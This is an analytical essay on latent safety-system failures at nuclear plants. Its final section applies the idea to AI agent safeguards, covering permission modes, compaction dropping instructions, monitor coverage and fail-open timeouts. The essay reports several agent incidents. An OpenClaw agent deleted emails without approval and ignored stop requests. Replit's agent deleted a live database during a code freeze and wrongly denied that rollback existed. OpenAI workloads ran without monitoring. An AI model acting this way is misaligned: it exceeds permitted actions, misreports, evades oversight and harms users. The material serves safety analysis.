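Most of these examples concern dirt, stiffness or wear, which belong to *H* in the earlier model, but gas in a pipe is a matter of configuration, as it was at Palo Verde. The NRC cited a plant whose staff vented the residual heat removal pumps immediately before each test. Such a pump might pass every test and still be full of gas for most of the months in between. The NRC accepts venting before a test if staff check how much gas comes out and assess whether the pump would have worked with the gas still in it. It also accepts weekly venting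 if the tests are held at unrelated times.

A test can miss a valve or switch position that disables a safety function if staff set up the equipment first, as they might have done with the breakers at Oskarshamn-2. At Buncefield, raising the lever for the test also moved it out of its disabled position.

Inspectors are rightly expected to ask whether the equipment would have failed without the preparation, but usually nobody can answer unless staff recorded the equipment's condition before changing it.

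### Gaps between partial tests

The signal that starts an emergency pump passes through sensors, relays, logic circuits and a breaker. Plants often test this chain in sections, partly because a complete test would start equipment that operators do not want on while the plant is running. Instrument technicians might test from the sensor to a relay, and electricians from the next relay to the pump. The tests cover the whole chain only if each section overlaps the next.

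On 15 July 1994, staff reviewing test procedures at Fermi 2, a boiling water reactor in Michigan, found that the procedures did not cover the wires connecting the electrical side of the residual heat removal pumps to the instrument logic. One set of procedures covered the electrical side, and another covered the logic. The tests also did not check that a pump's breaker would stay open when its supply voltage was too low.

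The NRC's *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1996), sent to all American plants as Generic Letter 96-01, reports that Fermi's staff then widened their review and kept finding gaps until November. The gaps affected the core spray system, the reactor protection system and the switches that transfer control to an alternate shutdown panel, among others.

Some of these gaps came from parallel paths. At Fermi, the emergency core cooling logic could start a diesel generator in several ways, and the tests did not check each way separately. Suppose that either of two signals should start the generator:

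| Signals sent in the test | Both paths work | Second path is dead |
|---|---|---|
| Both | starts | **starts** |
| First only | starts | starts |
| Second only | starts | does not start |

When either of two signals is enough, a test that sends both gives the same result whether or not the second path works, so finding a fault there requires sending the second signal alone. The auxiliary feedwater circuit at Turkey Point was similar, because a red flag on either main pump's switch was enough to arm it. A test with both flags red would have succeeded without covering the case where only one pump was running and its flag was green.

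The NRC had already published five notices about incomplete logic tests between 1988 and 1993, and a sixth in March 1995 that covered Fermi and five other reactors. The 1996 letter asked every plant to compare its circuit diagrams with its test procedures for the reactor protection system, the logic that starts the emergency systems, and the logic that connects equipment to the diesel generators. The comparison had to include parallel paths and interlocks, as well as bypasses and inhibit circuits, whose purpose is to stop a safety function from acting. The NRC estimated that a plant would need about 2,000 hours of work to respond.

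The harm seems to have been small. In most cases, the untested circuits worked once tested. The NRC thought that tests usually missed only very small portions of the logic, and it knew of no event in which such a gap had caused a safety system to fail to respond. It still asked for the review because a fault in an untested portion could go undetected for a long time and because plants had repeatedly failed to act on its notices.

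The review's comparison of diagrams with procedures could show whether the tests covered every wire and contact, but not whether they covered every combination of switch positions that crews produce.

### Tests that disable equipment

Tests can also create latent failures, as they did at Oskarshamn-2 and Ringhals-4. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Common Cause Pre-Initiator Human Failure Events* (2025), the study of 51 complete failures discussed earlier, lists surveillance testing as the triggering act 14 times.

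In one example from the 2022 study, the valves of the fuel transfer pumps were in the wrong position after a test, so the diesel generators' day tanks could not be refilled. The generators would presumably have started normally and then run out of fuel, so a short test run would not have revealed the problem. In another example, at a different plant, following the instructions left one of four level transmitters in the wrong operating mode. The Nuclear Energy Agency recommends adding a step to check the mode after the test.

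Testing can also damage equipment. One plant discharged its batteries further than recommended in every test, which shortened their life. Another plant's procedure called for applying compressed air to the starting mechanism of the diesel generators while the engines were running. This damaged the mechanism, and the generators then failed to start.

All the redundant components failed in eight of the 59 events. In two of those eight, the cause was a test procedure for other equipment that disabled the automatic start of the diesel generators. One procedure, for a turbine-driven emergency power supply, disabled all the generators at once, but the staff running the test knew the plant well and soon noticed. The other included a step to lock out the automatic start of both generators, and the error remained because the plant did not properly monitor changes to its procedures. Someone who reviewed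 only the diesel generator tests would have missed both errors.

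## How much unavailability these failures cause

Engineers measure standby equipment by its *unavailability*, the fraction of time it would not work if the plant needed it. The earlier model of failure on demand has one term for broken parts and another for bad configuration states. The term for broken parts has a standard formula, while the configuration term is simpler to write down but much harder to measure.

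### Parts that break between tests

Suppose a pump breaks at random at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The crew tests it every T hours, and for now assume that each test finds any failure and that repairs take no time. Just after a test, the pump works. After t hours, the chance that it has broken is about λt, provided this is a small number. The chance rises in a straight line to λT, and then the next test brings it back to zero. The average is half the peak:

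average unavailability = λT/2.

If λ is 0.00001 per hour (one failure in about 11 years) and T is 720 hours (a monthly test), the unavailability is 0.0036, or about 32 hours a year.

Now add a second pump, either of which is enough. The safety function fails only if both pumps are broken, and if they break independently the chance of that is (λt)². When the crew tests both pumps at the same time, the average is

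(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (λt)² dt = λ²T²/3 = 0.000017.

This is a third more than the square of 0.0036, because both pumps are furthest from their last test at the same moment. *Reliability* (2024), by the 61508 Association, an industry group for automatic safety systems, also works out the case where the pumps are tested in turn, half an interval apart, which lowers the figure to 0.000011. With either schedule, the second pump makes the safety function hundreds of times more reliable, at least in theory.

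### Failures that the test cannot reveal

Real tests miss some failures. Let the *coverage* C be the share of failures that the test can reveal. The others accumulate until the crew replaces the pump or tests it far more thoroughly, which happens every M hours. The average for one pump is then

CλT/2 + (1 − C)λM/2.

Take a coverage of 90 per cent and a replacement every ten years:

| | Monthly test | Weekly test |
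|---|---|---|
| Test reveals every failure | 0.0036 | 0.0008 |
| Test reveals 90 per cent of failures | 0.047 | 0.045 |

The 10 per cent of failures that tests miss make the pump's unavailability 13 times higher, and testing weekly hardly reduces it. With two pumps, the probability that both are unavailable rises from 0.000017 to about 0.003. If the pumps are never replaced, hidden failures accumulate until a real demand exposes them.

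Even this formula underestimates the unavailability caused by some of the faults in the Nuclear Energy Agency's testing study, such as the undersized battery. It assumes that equipment starts out working and fails later, so a hidden failure lasts half the interval on average, but a fault present from the first day lasts the whole interval.

### A state that disables every train

A configuration state has no failure rate in this sense, so its unavailability is the fraction of time the plant spends in it. This equals the number of times the state occurs per year, multiplied by the hours it lasts each time and divided by the 8,760 hours in a year.

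If one procedure puts every train into the state, the trains are all out of service during the same hours. The fraction is then the unavailability of the whole safety function, and there is nothing to square. Suppose a procedure blocks both trains for one week a year. The unavailability is 168/8,760, or 0.019, about a thousand times the figure for two pumps breaking independently. A third train does not change this:

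| Trains | All broken at once | All blocked one week a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0036 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.000017 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.00000009 | 0.019 |

With two trains, a block lasting nine minutes a year would do as much harm as all the independent breakdowns put together.

The factor of a thousand depends heavily on the assumption that the trains fail independently. Analysts often assume that a fixed share of equipment failures disables all trains at once. If that share is 5 per cent, broken parts alone make both trains unavailable about 0.0002 of the time, and the blocked week is only about a hundred times worse. That is still a large difference, but the larger ratio assumes unrealistically reliable pumps.

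The other assumption is that demands are no more likely in the blocked week than in any other. Lydell notes that mispositioned equipment is typically a problem around annual refuelling outages, when staff are busier and shift handovers are harder. If demands came three times as often in that week, both trains would be blocked for more than 5 per cent of all demands. Demands at such times might also be less severe than usual, as at Trojan, where the fuel was producing little heat after a long shutdown.

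### How long mispositioned equipment goes unnoticed

Lydell's 1998 survey gives some idea of how long these states last. The Swedish regulator commissioned it after the events at Oskarshamn-2 and Ringhals-4. It covers 1980 to 1997 and draws on American and Swedish event reports and an international reporting system. Lydell made spot checks of these sources, found well over 300 events and documented 95.

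A chart in the survey shows the time before discovery for 56 events. Lydell had not yet obtained the full reports for many of the others.

| Time before discovery | Events |
|---|---|
| Up to 24 hours | 26 |
| 1 to 30 days | 16 |
| 30 days to 1 year | 9 |
| More than 1 year | 5 |

Lydell concludes that staff discover most such events within minutes or a couple of hours, but fewer than half of the events in the chart ended within a day. Perhaps the 200 or more undocumented events were shorter.

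The few long events contribute most to unavailability. The 42 events in the top two rows lasted at most about 12,000 hours in total, while the five in the bottom row lasted at least 43,800 hours in total. Eliminating every mistake that crews catch within a day would hardly change a plant's average unavailability.

The survey can't provide a rate, because spot checks do not count all the events or the years of operation in which they happened. It also mixes events that disabled one train with events that disabled several. Lydell judges that most plants, if not all, have at least one event a year in which safety equipment is partly or completely unavailable for some time. One event a year lasting a day would give an unavailability of 0.003. But the 56 events in the chart lasted at least 900 hours on average, and one event of that length a year would give 0.1. The second figure is surely too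 high, because surveyors are more likely to notice long events, but the survey gives no way of choosing a number in between.

Lydell also reports no significant difference between good and poor performers in how often these events recur. The evidence seems to be four randomly picked NRC performance reviews, all of which mention recurring problems of this kind. These reviews show that well-regarded plants have the problem too, but not that they have it equally often.

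### How often human error disables every component

The Nuclear Energy Agency has better data for this purpose, because the countries in its common-cause failure project also record how long they observed the equipment. For its 2025 report, analysts searched the database for pre-initiator human failures. They did this by code, selecting events in which the recorded cause was human action, maintenance or an inadequate procedure, and in which shared operation, testing or maintenance had spread the problem to several components. The results depend strongly on how severe the event was:

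| Severity | All events | Potential human failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every component failed completely | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| At least two failed completely, but not all | 227 | 53 | 23% |
| Several slightly impaired, at least one still working | 406 | 57 | 14% |
| All events, including two categories not shown | 1,709 | 397 | 23% |

Human failures account for less than a quarter of all the events but nearly half of the complete failures. Using a statistical test, the agency calculated a probability of about 3 in 10 billion that so large a difference would arise by chance. Human failures made up 8 of the 9 complete failures of motor-operated valves and 21 of the 45 complete failures of centrifugal pumps.

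One would expect this from the formulas above. Wear affects each pump at a different speed, so usually at least one still works when the crew finds the problem. An open breaker disables a pump completely, and the same instruction opens the breakers of all the pumps. But reporting may exaggerate the contrast. If a technician leaves one valve slightly out of position and corrects it an hour later, the event may never reach an international database.

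Most of the 51 complete failures discussed earlier are among these 64, but the set of 51 leaves out events from countries that had left the project and adds a few others. The figure of 76 per cent for those with procedures as the main root cause depends on how the agency defines a root cause. By direct cause alone, the records list 26 events under human actions, 24 under procedures and one under maintenance. The root cause combines the direct cause with codes for what linked the failures and how the plant corrected the problem. Plants tend to respond to almost any lapse by rewriting a procedure, so this method is probably biased towards procedures. "Between half and three-quarters" would be a safer summary than 76 per cent.

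These failures also tended to last a long time. The agency classes 28 of the 51 as high-latency, including 17 of unknown duration. In eight cases, staff discovered the problem when the safety function was actually needed.

#### A rough estimate

*The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) gives newer totals for the same database, which now has 2,197 events, 173 of them complete failures, from 209,430 *group-years*. A group is a set of similar components doing the same job in one system at one plant, such as its emergency diesel generators, and a group-year is one group observed for one year.

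That is one complete failure in about 1,200 group-years. If human failures still make up 47 per cent of these, as in the earlier data, they occur about once in 2,600 group-years. If each lasts a month, the average unavailability from this cause is about 0.00003, roughly twice the figure for two independent pumps in the worked example. If each lasts a year, it is about 0.0004.

Both estimates are far below 0.019, so the plant in the worked example, which blocks both trains for a week every year, is much worse than the average in this database. Some equipment also does much worse than average. Diesel generator groups had 36 complete failures in 7,259 group-years, or about one every 200 group-years. A plant also has many groups, and in some accidents losing any one of several would be serious.

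The estimates are probably also too low. The database records component failures, so it may not include a blocked start signal that leaves every pump in working order. Chatri and colleagues also warn that reporting criteria differ between countries, so an event with minor impairments may be reportable in one country but not another.

### How risk models estimate these errors

A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a plant would suffer an accident such as core damage by combining the frequency of events that could start one with the chances that safety equipment fails. These models include human errors made before the accident begins. *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues, 2005), a guide for the NRC, sets out the usual approach. Analysts search the plant's routine tests, repairs and calibrations for actions that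 could leave equipment unavailable. They drop the ones that don't need modelling, add the rest to the model as possible failures, and give each a probability.

Analysts usually estimate the probability from a basic error rate, which they raise for factors such as fatigue or poor instructions and lower if someone checks the work afterwards. Bridges and Thomas (2012), in *Accounting for Human Error Probability in SIL Verification Calculations*, apply this method to automatic shutdown systems in the process industries. They put the lowest achievable error rate for a routine task at about 0.01 per step and the worst they have observed at 0.2. They use 0.02, about the average at the sites that Bridges's consulting firm visited over ten years. They also cite studies of relief valves, where the rate of comparable errors was between 0.01 and 0.04 despite written procedures and multiple checks.

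As in the earlier example of a valve left shut after tests, an error rate of 2 per cent per test makes a train unavailable for 2 per cent of the time. For two trains, the analyst also needs the chance that someone who makes the error on one will repeat it on the other. Bridges and Thomas take their equations for this from a nuclear handbook published in 1983. With a basic rate of 0.02 they give:

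| Dependence between the two tasks | Typical situation | Chance of repeating the error | Both trains disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Different people, or several days apart | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Low | Same person on successive days, with a written entry for each component | 0.07 | 0.0014 |
| Moderate | Same person, more than four hours apart | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| High | Same person, within two hours | 0.51 | 0.01 |
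| Complete | Same person, within two hours, with the first result in view | 1 | 0.02 |

Even the figure in the top row is more than 20 times the 0.000017 for broken pumps. Yet according to Bridges and Thomas, most reliability calculations for shutdown systems count only hardware failures, not human error. They cite a 2008 explosion that killed two people at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, where someone had bypassed a safety function to make startup easier.

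Bridges and Thomas advise companies on human error, so they have an interest in finding that it matters, and they concede that the industry needs more data to confirm that test errors and forgotten bypasses are the main causes of unavailability. Even so, a company can't claim that a shutdown system will fail no more than once in 1,000 demands if there is a one-in-50 chance that somebody has left it bypassed.

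#### What the models leave out

The basic error rates are not well supported, because the handbook behind much of this work relied on expert judgement and a small amount of data, mostly from outside nuclear power. Analysts still use its method, and *Investigation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Analyzing Pre-Initiators* (2023), from Idaho National Laboratory, compares it with two others on a calibration task and the restoration of a valve. In 1998, Lydell urged the Swedish regulator to check such probabilities against operating experience, especially for errors that disable several trains, and thought enough experience already existed to do so.

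A more serious gap is that the calculation covers only departures from a correct procedure. If the procedure itself is wrong, the chance of "error" is close to 1 and dependence between tasks is complete, even when different people do them many days apart. An analyst could enter those values in the model only after discovering that the procedure was wrong, and the plant would presumably correct it then.

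Risk models partly account for faulty procedures, because analysts separately estimate common-cause failures from past events, many of which had procedural causes. The Nuclear Energy Agency recommends using both methods for this reason, though it warns that this may count some errors twice. Past events give at best an average across many plants, so analysts can't use them to determine whether a particular plant has a procedure that disables both trains.

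### Cases that nobody has found

Databases include only events that somebody noticed, and crews can restore a disabled safety function without knowing it was disabled. At North Anna in 1982, an ordinary startup would have cleared the block on safety injection as a side effect. If that had happened before anyone noticed the block, there might have been no report.

Any survey with a closing date will miss some states that have not ended yet, and it is more likely to miss one that lasts ten years than one that lasts ten days. The events that contribute most to unavailability are therefore the most likely to be missing from the count.

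When Lydell's survey ended in 1997, the sump pipes at Palo Verde's three reactors were still empty and nobody had reported this. They had been empty for about 30 reactor-years in total, or some 260,000 hours, which is six times the minimum total for the five longest events in Lydell's chart. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because the air in the pipes might not have stopped the pumps in every accident, but this one unreported condition could have caused more unavailability than all the events in the survey combined.

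## AI agent safeguards that depend on deployment settings

An AI agent can edit files, run programs, send email or change a database, while a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. The agent's safety functions include asking a person before it deletes anything, refusing dangerous commands and alerting someone when a task goes wrong. Each of these functions works only under certain settings, so it can fail even when no part is broken.

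The evidence for AI agents is weaker than for nuclear power. Most documented cases come from users' posts, company statements and news reports, and few, if any, have had an investigation like the one at Palo Verde.

### From an instruction to an action

An agent's core is a language model, a program that takes in text and outputs text. The model can't delete a file by itself. The software around it, called the *scaffold*, gives it instructions, tools, memory and permissions. One well-documented example is Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as the layer that provides the tools and manages the model's input.

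Suppose a user asks the agent to free some disk space but to check with them before deleting anything. In Claude Code, one action then goes roughly like this:

1. The scaffold assembles the model's input from general instructions, standing instructions that the user keeps in a file, descriptions of the tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model outputs a *tool call*, a structured request such as a command to delete a certain folder. Nothing has happened to the folder yet.
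3. The scaffold compares the call with its rules. A deny rule blocks the call, and an ask rule makes the scaffold prompt the user.
4. If neither applies, the permission mode or an allow rule may approve the call at once.
5. For the remaining calls, the scaffold may prompt the user or, in one mode, run a classifier, a program that judges actions before they happen.
6. If the call gets through, the scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the conversation.

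The model then receives the longer conversation and outputs its next call. This cycle repeats until the task is done, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. A *monitor* is a program, model or person that checks the agent's inputs, reasoning or actions. The monitor may intervene before step 6 or read the record later.

Only step 1 contains the user's request to check first. Anthropic explains that the scaffold enforces permission rules, while instructions influence what the model tries to do but not what the scaffold allows. An ask rule for deletions, like an interlock on a factory machine, would stop the command at step 3 whatever the model had output. A typed instruction is more like a notice beside the machine, because it works only if it is still in the model's input and the model follows it.

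An agent's *deployment configuration* is its version of a configuration state. It includes the mode, the rules, the text in the model's input, the monitor's coverage and the destination of the monitor's alerts.

#### A check that never runs

Developers who build agents on Claude Code can add their own permission check near the end of this chain. If an earlier step approves a call, the call never reaches that check, and Anthropic warns that the check is then "silently bypassed".

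A developer might write a check that refuses to delete anything in a folder of customer files. Months later, a colleague who is tired of approval prompts might add the deletion tool to the list of pre-approved tools. The check is then still in the program and would pass any test that called it directly, but the scaffold no longer calls it. In the earlier model, *H* is true and *c* is outside *S*. The failure stays hidden until the agent tries to delete a customer's file, so it is latent in the strict sense.

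The mode that skips permission prompts also skips the developer's check, so the two safeguards are not independent. Deny rules are more reliable because, according to Anthropic, they block in every mode, including this one.

### Safeguards and the settings they need

| Safeguard | Setting it depends on | Procedure that changes the setting | What the operator would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Permission mode and list of pre-approved tools | A user changes the mode or pre-approves a tool to avoid interruptions | Fewer prompts, which looks like smoother work |
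| Standing instructions, such as "ask before deleting" | Whether the text is still in the model's input | The scaffold summarises a long conversation | Often nothing until the agent acts |
| Tool permissions | Deny, ask and allow rules, and the accounts the agent can use | Someone connects a new tool or gives the agent a more powerful login | Tasks succeed that used to fail |
| Separation of test and live data | Which database the agent's connection leads to | A team puts a prototype into real use and keeps the old connection | Nothing, while the agent only reads or adds records |
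| Monitor coverage of new workloads | Whether each new job starts with a monitor attached | A person or an agent launches a job in a new way | No alerts, as when all is well |
| Alert routing | Who receives alerts, and at what level of severity | A team reorganises or replaces its chat channel | No alerts, as when all is well |
| Action when a monitor times out | Whether the scaffold then allows or blocks the call | Someone changes the setting to stop delays | If it allows, perhaps a line in a log; if it blocks, a stalled agent |

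In most rows, the operator would notice either nothing or an apparent improvement. As with the blocks that reactor crews used against false starts, the person who pre-approves a tool saves time the same day, and any harm comes later. The possible harm has also grown. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that edit files, run code or make payments rose from 27 to 65 per cent of the tools agents use.

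A permission can also widen without anyone editing it. Claude Code lets users pre-approve every tool from a particular outside server with a single rule. If the server's owner later adds a tool that deletes records, the rule would presumably cover that too. Claude Code ignores rules meant to pre-approve all tools regardless of source, so users who write one still get approval prompts.

The classifier in step 5 has a similar weakness. An organisation can list the code repositories, storage areas and web domains it trusts, and Anthropic recommends doing so to keep the classifier from blocking routine work. But if a team listed a storage area that held only test data and moved customer data there a year later, the entry would still apply and the classifier would be working as configured.

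#### What a monitor covers

Some monitors can stop an action, while others can only report it. In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents that reviewed the tool calls and the model's reasoning after each session ended and sent suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). A monitor like this can reveal that an agent keeps exceeding its instructions, but it can't stop the agent from deleting a database during a session.

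OpenAI estimates that monitoring agents continuously adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for their work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies currently decide what to monitor by engineering budget, not by risk. They also describe how Anthropic reduced the overhead of one set of classifiers from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent. A light check runs on all the traffic, and the full analysis runs only on the small share that the light check flags. This introduces another setting, because the threshold of the light check now determines which traffic gets the full analysis.

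Agents can also start other agents or launch jobs on other machines. If the launch procedure doesn't attach a monitor, the new job produces no alerts. A well-behaved job under full monitoring produces none either, so the absence of alerts doesn't reveal this latent gap. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some workloads started by its agents had run without the monitoring that covered the agents themselves. The company plans to require a monitoring safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload.

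An alert must also reach somebody who will act on it. A monitor whose alerts go to an abandoned mailbox would still pass a test that checked only whether it detected the problem. Too many alerts can have much the same effect as none. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71 per cent of staff in monitoring centres report burnout. Agent monitoring may differ, but the operators at Three Mile Island were also overwhelmed by alarms.

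#### When a monitor does not answer in time

A monitor that must approve each action will sometimes be slow or unreachable. A scaffold *fails open* if it then lets the action go ahead and *fails closed* if it blocks the action. Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 tool calls a day and the monitor times out on one in 500. A scaffold that fails open lets four unchecked actions through every day while the agents appear to work normally. One that fails closed interrupts work four times a day, and someone will probably complain about the interruptions.

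The crew at Arkansas Nuclear One had this choice with a faulty channel. Bypassing the channel was like failing open, and tripping it was like failing closed. Failing closed is not always safer, because stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could do more damage than letting it finish.

Agent scaffolds differ in whether they fail open or closed. In a mode that never prompts anyone, Claude Code fails closed by refusing calls that no allow rule can approve. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, fails open at one step that affects safety, although the step is not a monitor. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the scaffold replaces old messages with a summary when a conversation gets too long. If the summary takes too long and there is no earlier one to reuse, the scaffold drops the old messages without a new summary and continues. It logs this but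 posts no notice in the chat.

The developers have a sensible reason, since otherwise every later turn would wait out the same delay and the session would be unusable. The scaffold also keeps recent messages and the pending request. But any older instruction not yet included in a summary drops out of the model's input, and later summaries do not restore it.

### The deleted inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw to sort her email. She had tried it for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, where it suggested what to archive or delete and waited for her approval, and then told it to do the same with her real inbox.

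Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduces posts by Meta's safety director about an OpenClaw agent with access to her email. She had told the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails in bulk. Her screenshot shows her asking what it was doing, then telling it to stop in three different ways over the next three minutes while it continued to issue commands. She ran to the computer and shut the agent down. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

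#### How an instruction can disappear

A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When a conversation approaches this limit, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary, which is called *compaction*. Yue thinks that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. The toy inbox had never been large enough to trigger compaction.

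If so, her case resembles that of the Patriot battery at Dhahran, whose clock error grew the longer it ran. The agent's conversation grew with every email it read, until the scaffold compacted the conversation and the safeguard disappeared. Both systems had worked well in shorter or smaller use, and the people in charge had not changed any settings.

Compaction in OpenClaw is on by default and normally runs without notice. In the current version, when a history is too long, the summariser receives at most 160,000 characters of it. A quarter of that is for the user's older messages, each cut to 2,000 characters, which is enough for 20 messages of the maximum length. OpenClaw now also keeps a copy of the user's active request through repeated compactions. This would probably have preserved Yue's instruction, which was part of the request, but it might not preserve a general rule that a user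 gave days earlier in another message.

In Claude Code, where the user puts an instruction determines whether it survives compaction, which summarises the conversation so far. The scaffold reloads a project's main instruction file after compaction. Rules that apply only to certain folders or file types enter the conversation when the agent opens a matching file, and Anthropic states that they are lost when the conversation is summarised. A user who tests both kinds of instruction in a session too short to trigger compaction would see no difference.

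#### How good the evidence is

Yue's explanation is plausible but unproven. TechCrunch, a technology news site, could not independently verify what happened, according to the copy of its article in poweredbyai.app's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026). Yue had deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but she told a commenter that she might have missed one, which would be a different cause. The agent's later reply that it had violated her instruction is only weak evidence that the instruction had never left its input, because Yue had just been telling it to stop and had presumably complained about what it had done.

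If compaction removed the instruction, this was a latent failure in the strict sense, but probably a very short one. The agent waited for approval during the weeks with the toy inbox, so the configuration was inside *S* then. It left *S* when the scaffold dropped the instruction, and the next deletion exposed the failure, perhaps within seconds. If a leftover instruction to be proactive was responsible instead, the latent condition could have existed for weeks.

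The stop messages are a separate problem. Someone replied to Yue that OpenClaw stops working when it receives the word "stop". PC Gamer noted that she had sent longer messages containing the word but never the word alone, and acknowledged that the whole story might be untrue. If the reply was right, the agent had a working emergency stop that responded only to an exact wording, and Yue evidently did not know this. A user could run the agent for months without finding out, because they would have no reason to use the stop until something went wrong.

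### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

The most widely reported earlier case looks similar but was not latent. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building a prototype with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that the agent deleted his live database anyway. The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*.

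In his 18 July post announcing the loss, Lemkin complained that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes". Tom's Hardware also lists earlier problems, including overwritten code and invented data. The freeze had visibly failed several times, so the problem was not latent. Lemkin kept going because he liked much of the agent's work, which is understandable with a prototype. But the freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction, and he had good evidence that the agent did not follow it.

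The agent's access to live data is harder to classify. If Lemkin believed the agent was working on a copy, its access would be a latent failure, because reading and adding records looks the same on a copy as on the real database. The published accounts do not establish what he believed.

The case also includes the reverse of a latent failure, because the user had a safeguard he thought he lacked. The agent told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. But The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that restored earlier versions of a project, including its database. An agent's statement that a safeguard is or is not available is therefore poor evidence.

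### Grok's retired instructions, July 2025

At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, updated the software behind Grok, a chatbot that answers users' posts on the social network X. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed the update, which changed an "upstream code path" (code that runs before the model and affects what it receives) and unexpectedly reactivated retired instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

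Grok had already caused a scandal in May by engaging in Holocaust denial. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without review. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, asks what checks the company had actually introduced. By xAI's account, the July problem came from a change to the code that determined which instructions reached the model, so even a perfect review of prompts could have missed it. Similarly, the planners at Turkey Point in 2003 checked what each breaker supplied, but their list left out auxiliary feedwater.

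The code update may be only part of the explanation. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had deliberately told Grok over the preceding holiday weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The two changes came only days apart, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. A coding accident is also less embarrassing for xAI than a deliberate instruction.

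Neither change produced a latent failure in the strict sense. Grok answers posts all day, so its safeguard against hateful output is in constant use, and the failures were public within hours. Weakening that safeguard was more like shutting a main feedwater valve than an auxiliary one. The retired instructions were a latent error in James Reason's sense, since they sat in the code harmlessly until the update activated them. If the same update had changed how Grok responded to some rare request, it might have stayed in place for months.

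### Where the comparison with industrial plant holds

An agent's safeguard, like an emergency pump, needs both working parts and a suitable configuration. People change the configuration for reasons unrelated to safety, usually to save time, and the change often has no visible effect. One setting can disable several safeguards at once, as Claude Code's mode for skipping permission prompts does. If 50 agents load the same settings file, an unsafe rule in it affects all 50, just as one faulty procedure opened the breakers of both pumps at Oskarshamn-2. Adding agents that load the same file, or a second check that follows the same rule, gives no extra protection.

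The model's input is also roughly comparable to the dry sump pipe at Palo Verde. Every setting an agent's operator can see may be correct while the summary in the model's input is missing the sentence a safeguard depends on.

### Where the comparison fails

Settings change far more often in agents than in reactors. A reactor may spend months in one operating mode, while a user can switch an agent's permission mode many times in an afternoon, and compaction changes the model's input without anyone asking for it. Frequent short lapses can therefore add up to more time than a single long one. The block at North Anna lasted 22.5 hours, or about 0.3 per cent of a year if it happens once, while a five-minute lapse that happens 20 times a day takes up 7 per cent of the time.

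Demands on the safeguard are also more correlated with the configuration than the earlier calculation of unavailability assumed. The size of Yue's real inbox probably triggered the compaction, and the same inbox held the emails she wanted to keep. Long, important tasks are the most likely to outgrow the context window, so an average over all of an agent's work would understate the risk in its most important work.

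Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, even with identical settings. In the plant model, a configuration was either in *S* or outside it. For a safeguard that relies on the model following an instruction, it is more accurate to give each configuration *c* a probability *p(c)* that the safeguard works. With healthy parts,

P(failure) = Σ P(*c*) × (1 − *p(c)*),

where the sum covers all the configurations in which a demand might come.

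Suppose an agent asks before deleting 99 per cent of the time while the instruction is in its input and 30 per cent of the time after compaction has removed it. If a tenth of all deletions come after such a loss, the chance that a deletion goes ahead without approval is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.079.

Nearly nine-tenths of these failures come from the tenth of deletions made in the bad configuration. With the instruction in place, the agent still makes 1 per cent of deletions without approval, so the chance of at least one unapproved deletion in 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Unlike a reactor crew, which can expect water to flow when every valve is in the right position, an operator who checks that every instruction is in place can't be sure that the agent will follow it the next time.

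Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, said in an interview for *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) that a system that is right on 95 per cent of steps "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. Models have become much more reliable since then, but people also give them longer tasks, and a system that is right on 99.9 per cent of steps has about the same chance over 1,000 steps. These calculations overstate the problem for ordinary work, because agents often notice and correct their own mistakes. They apply better to irreversible actions, such as sending a payment, where a later correction may not help.

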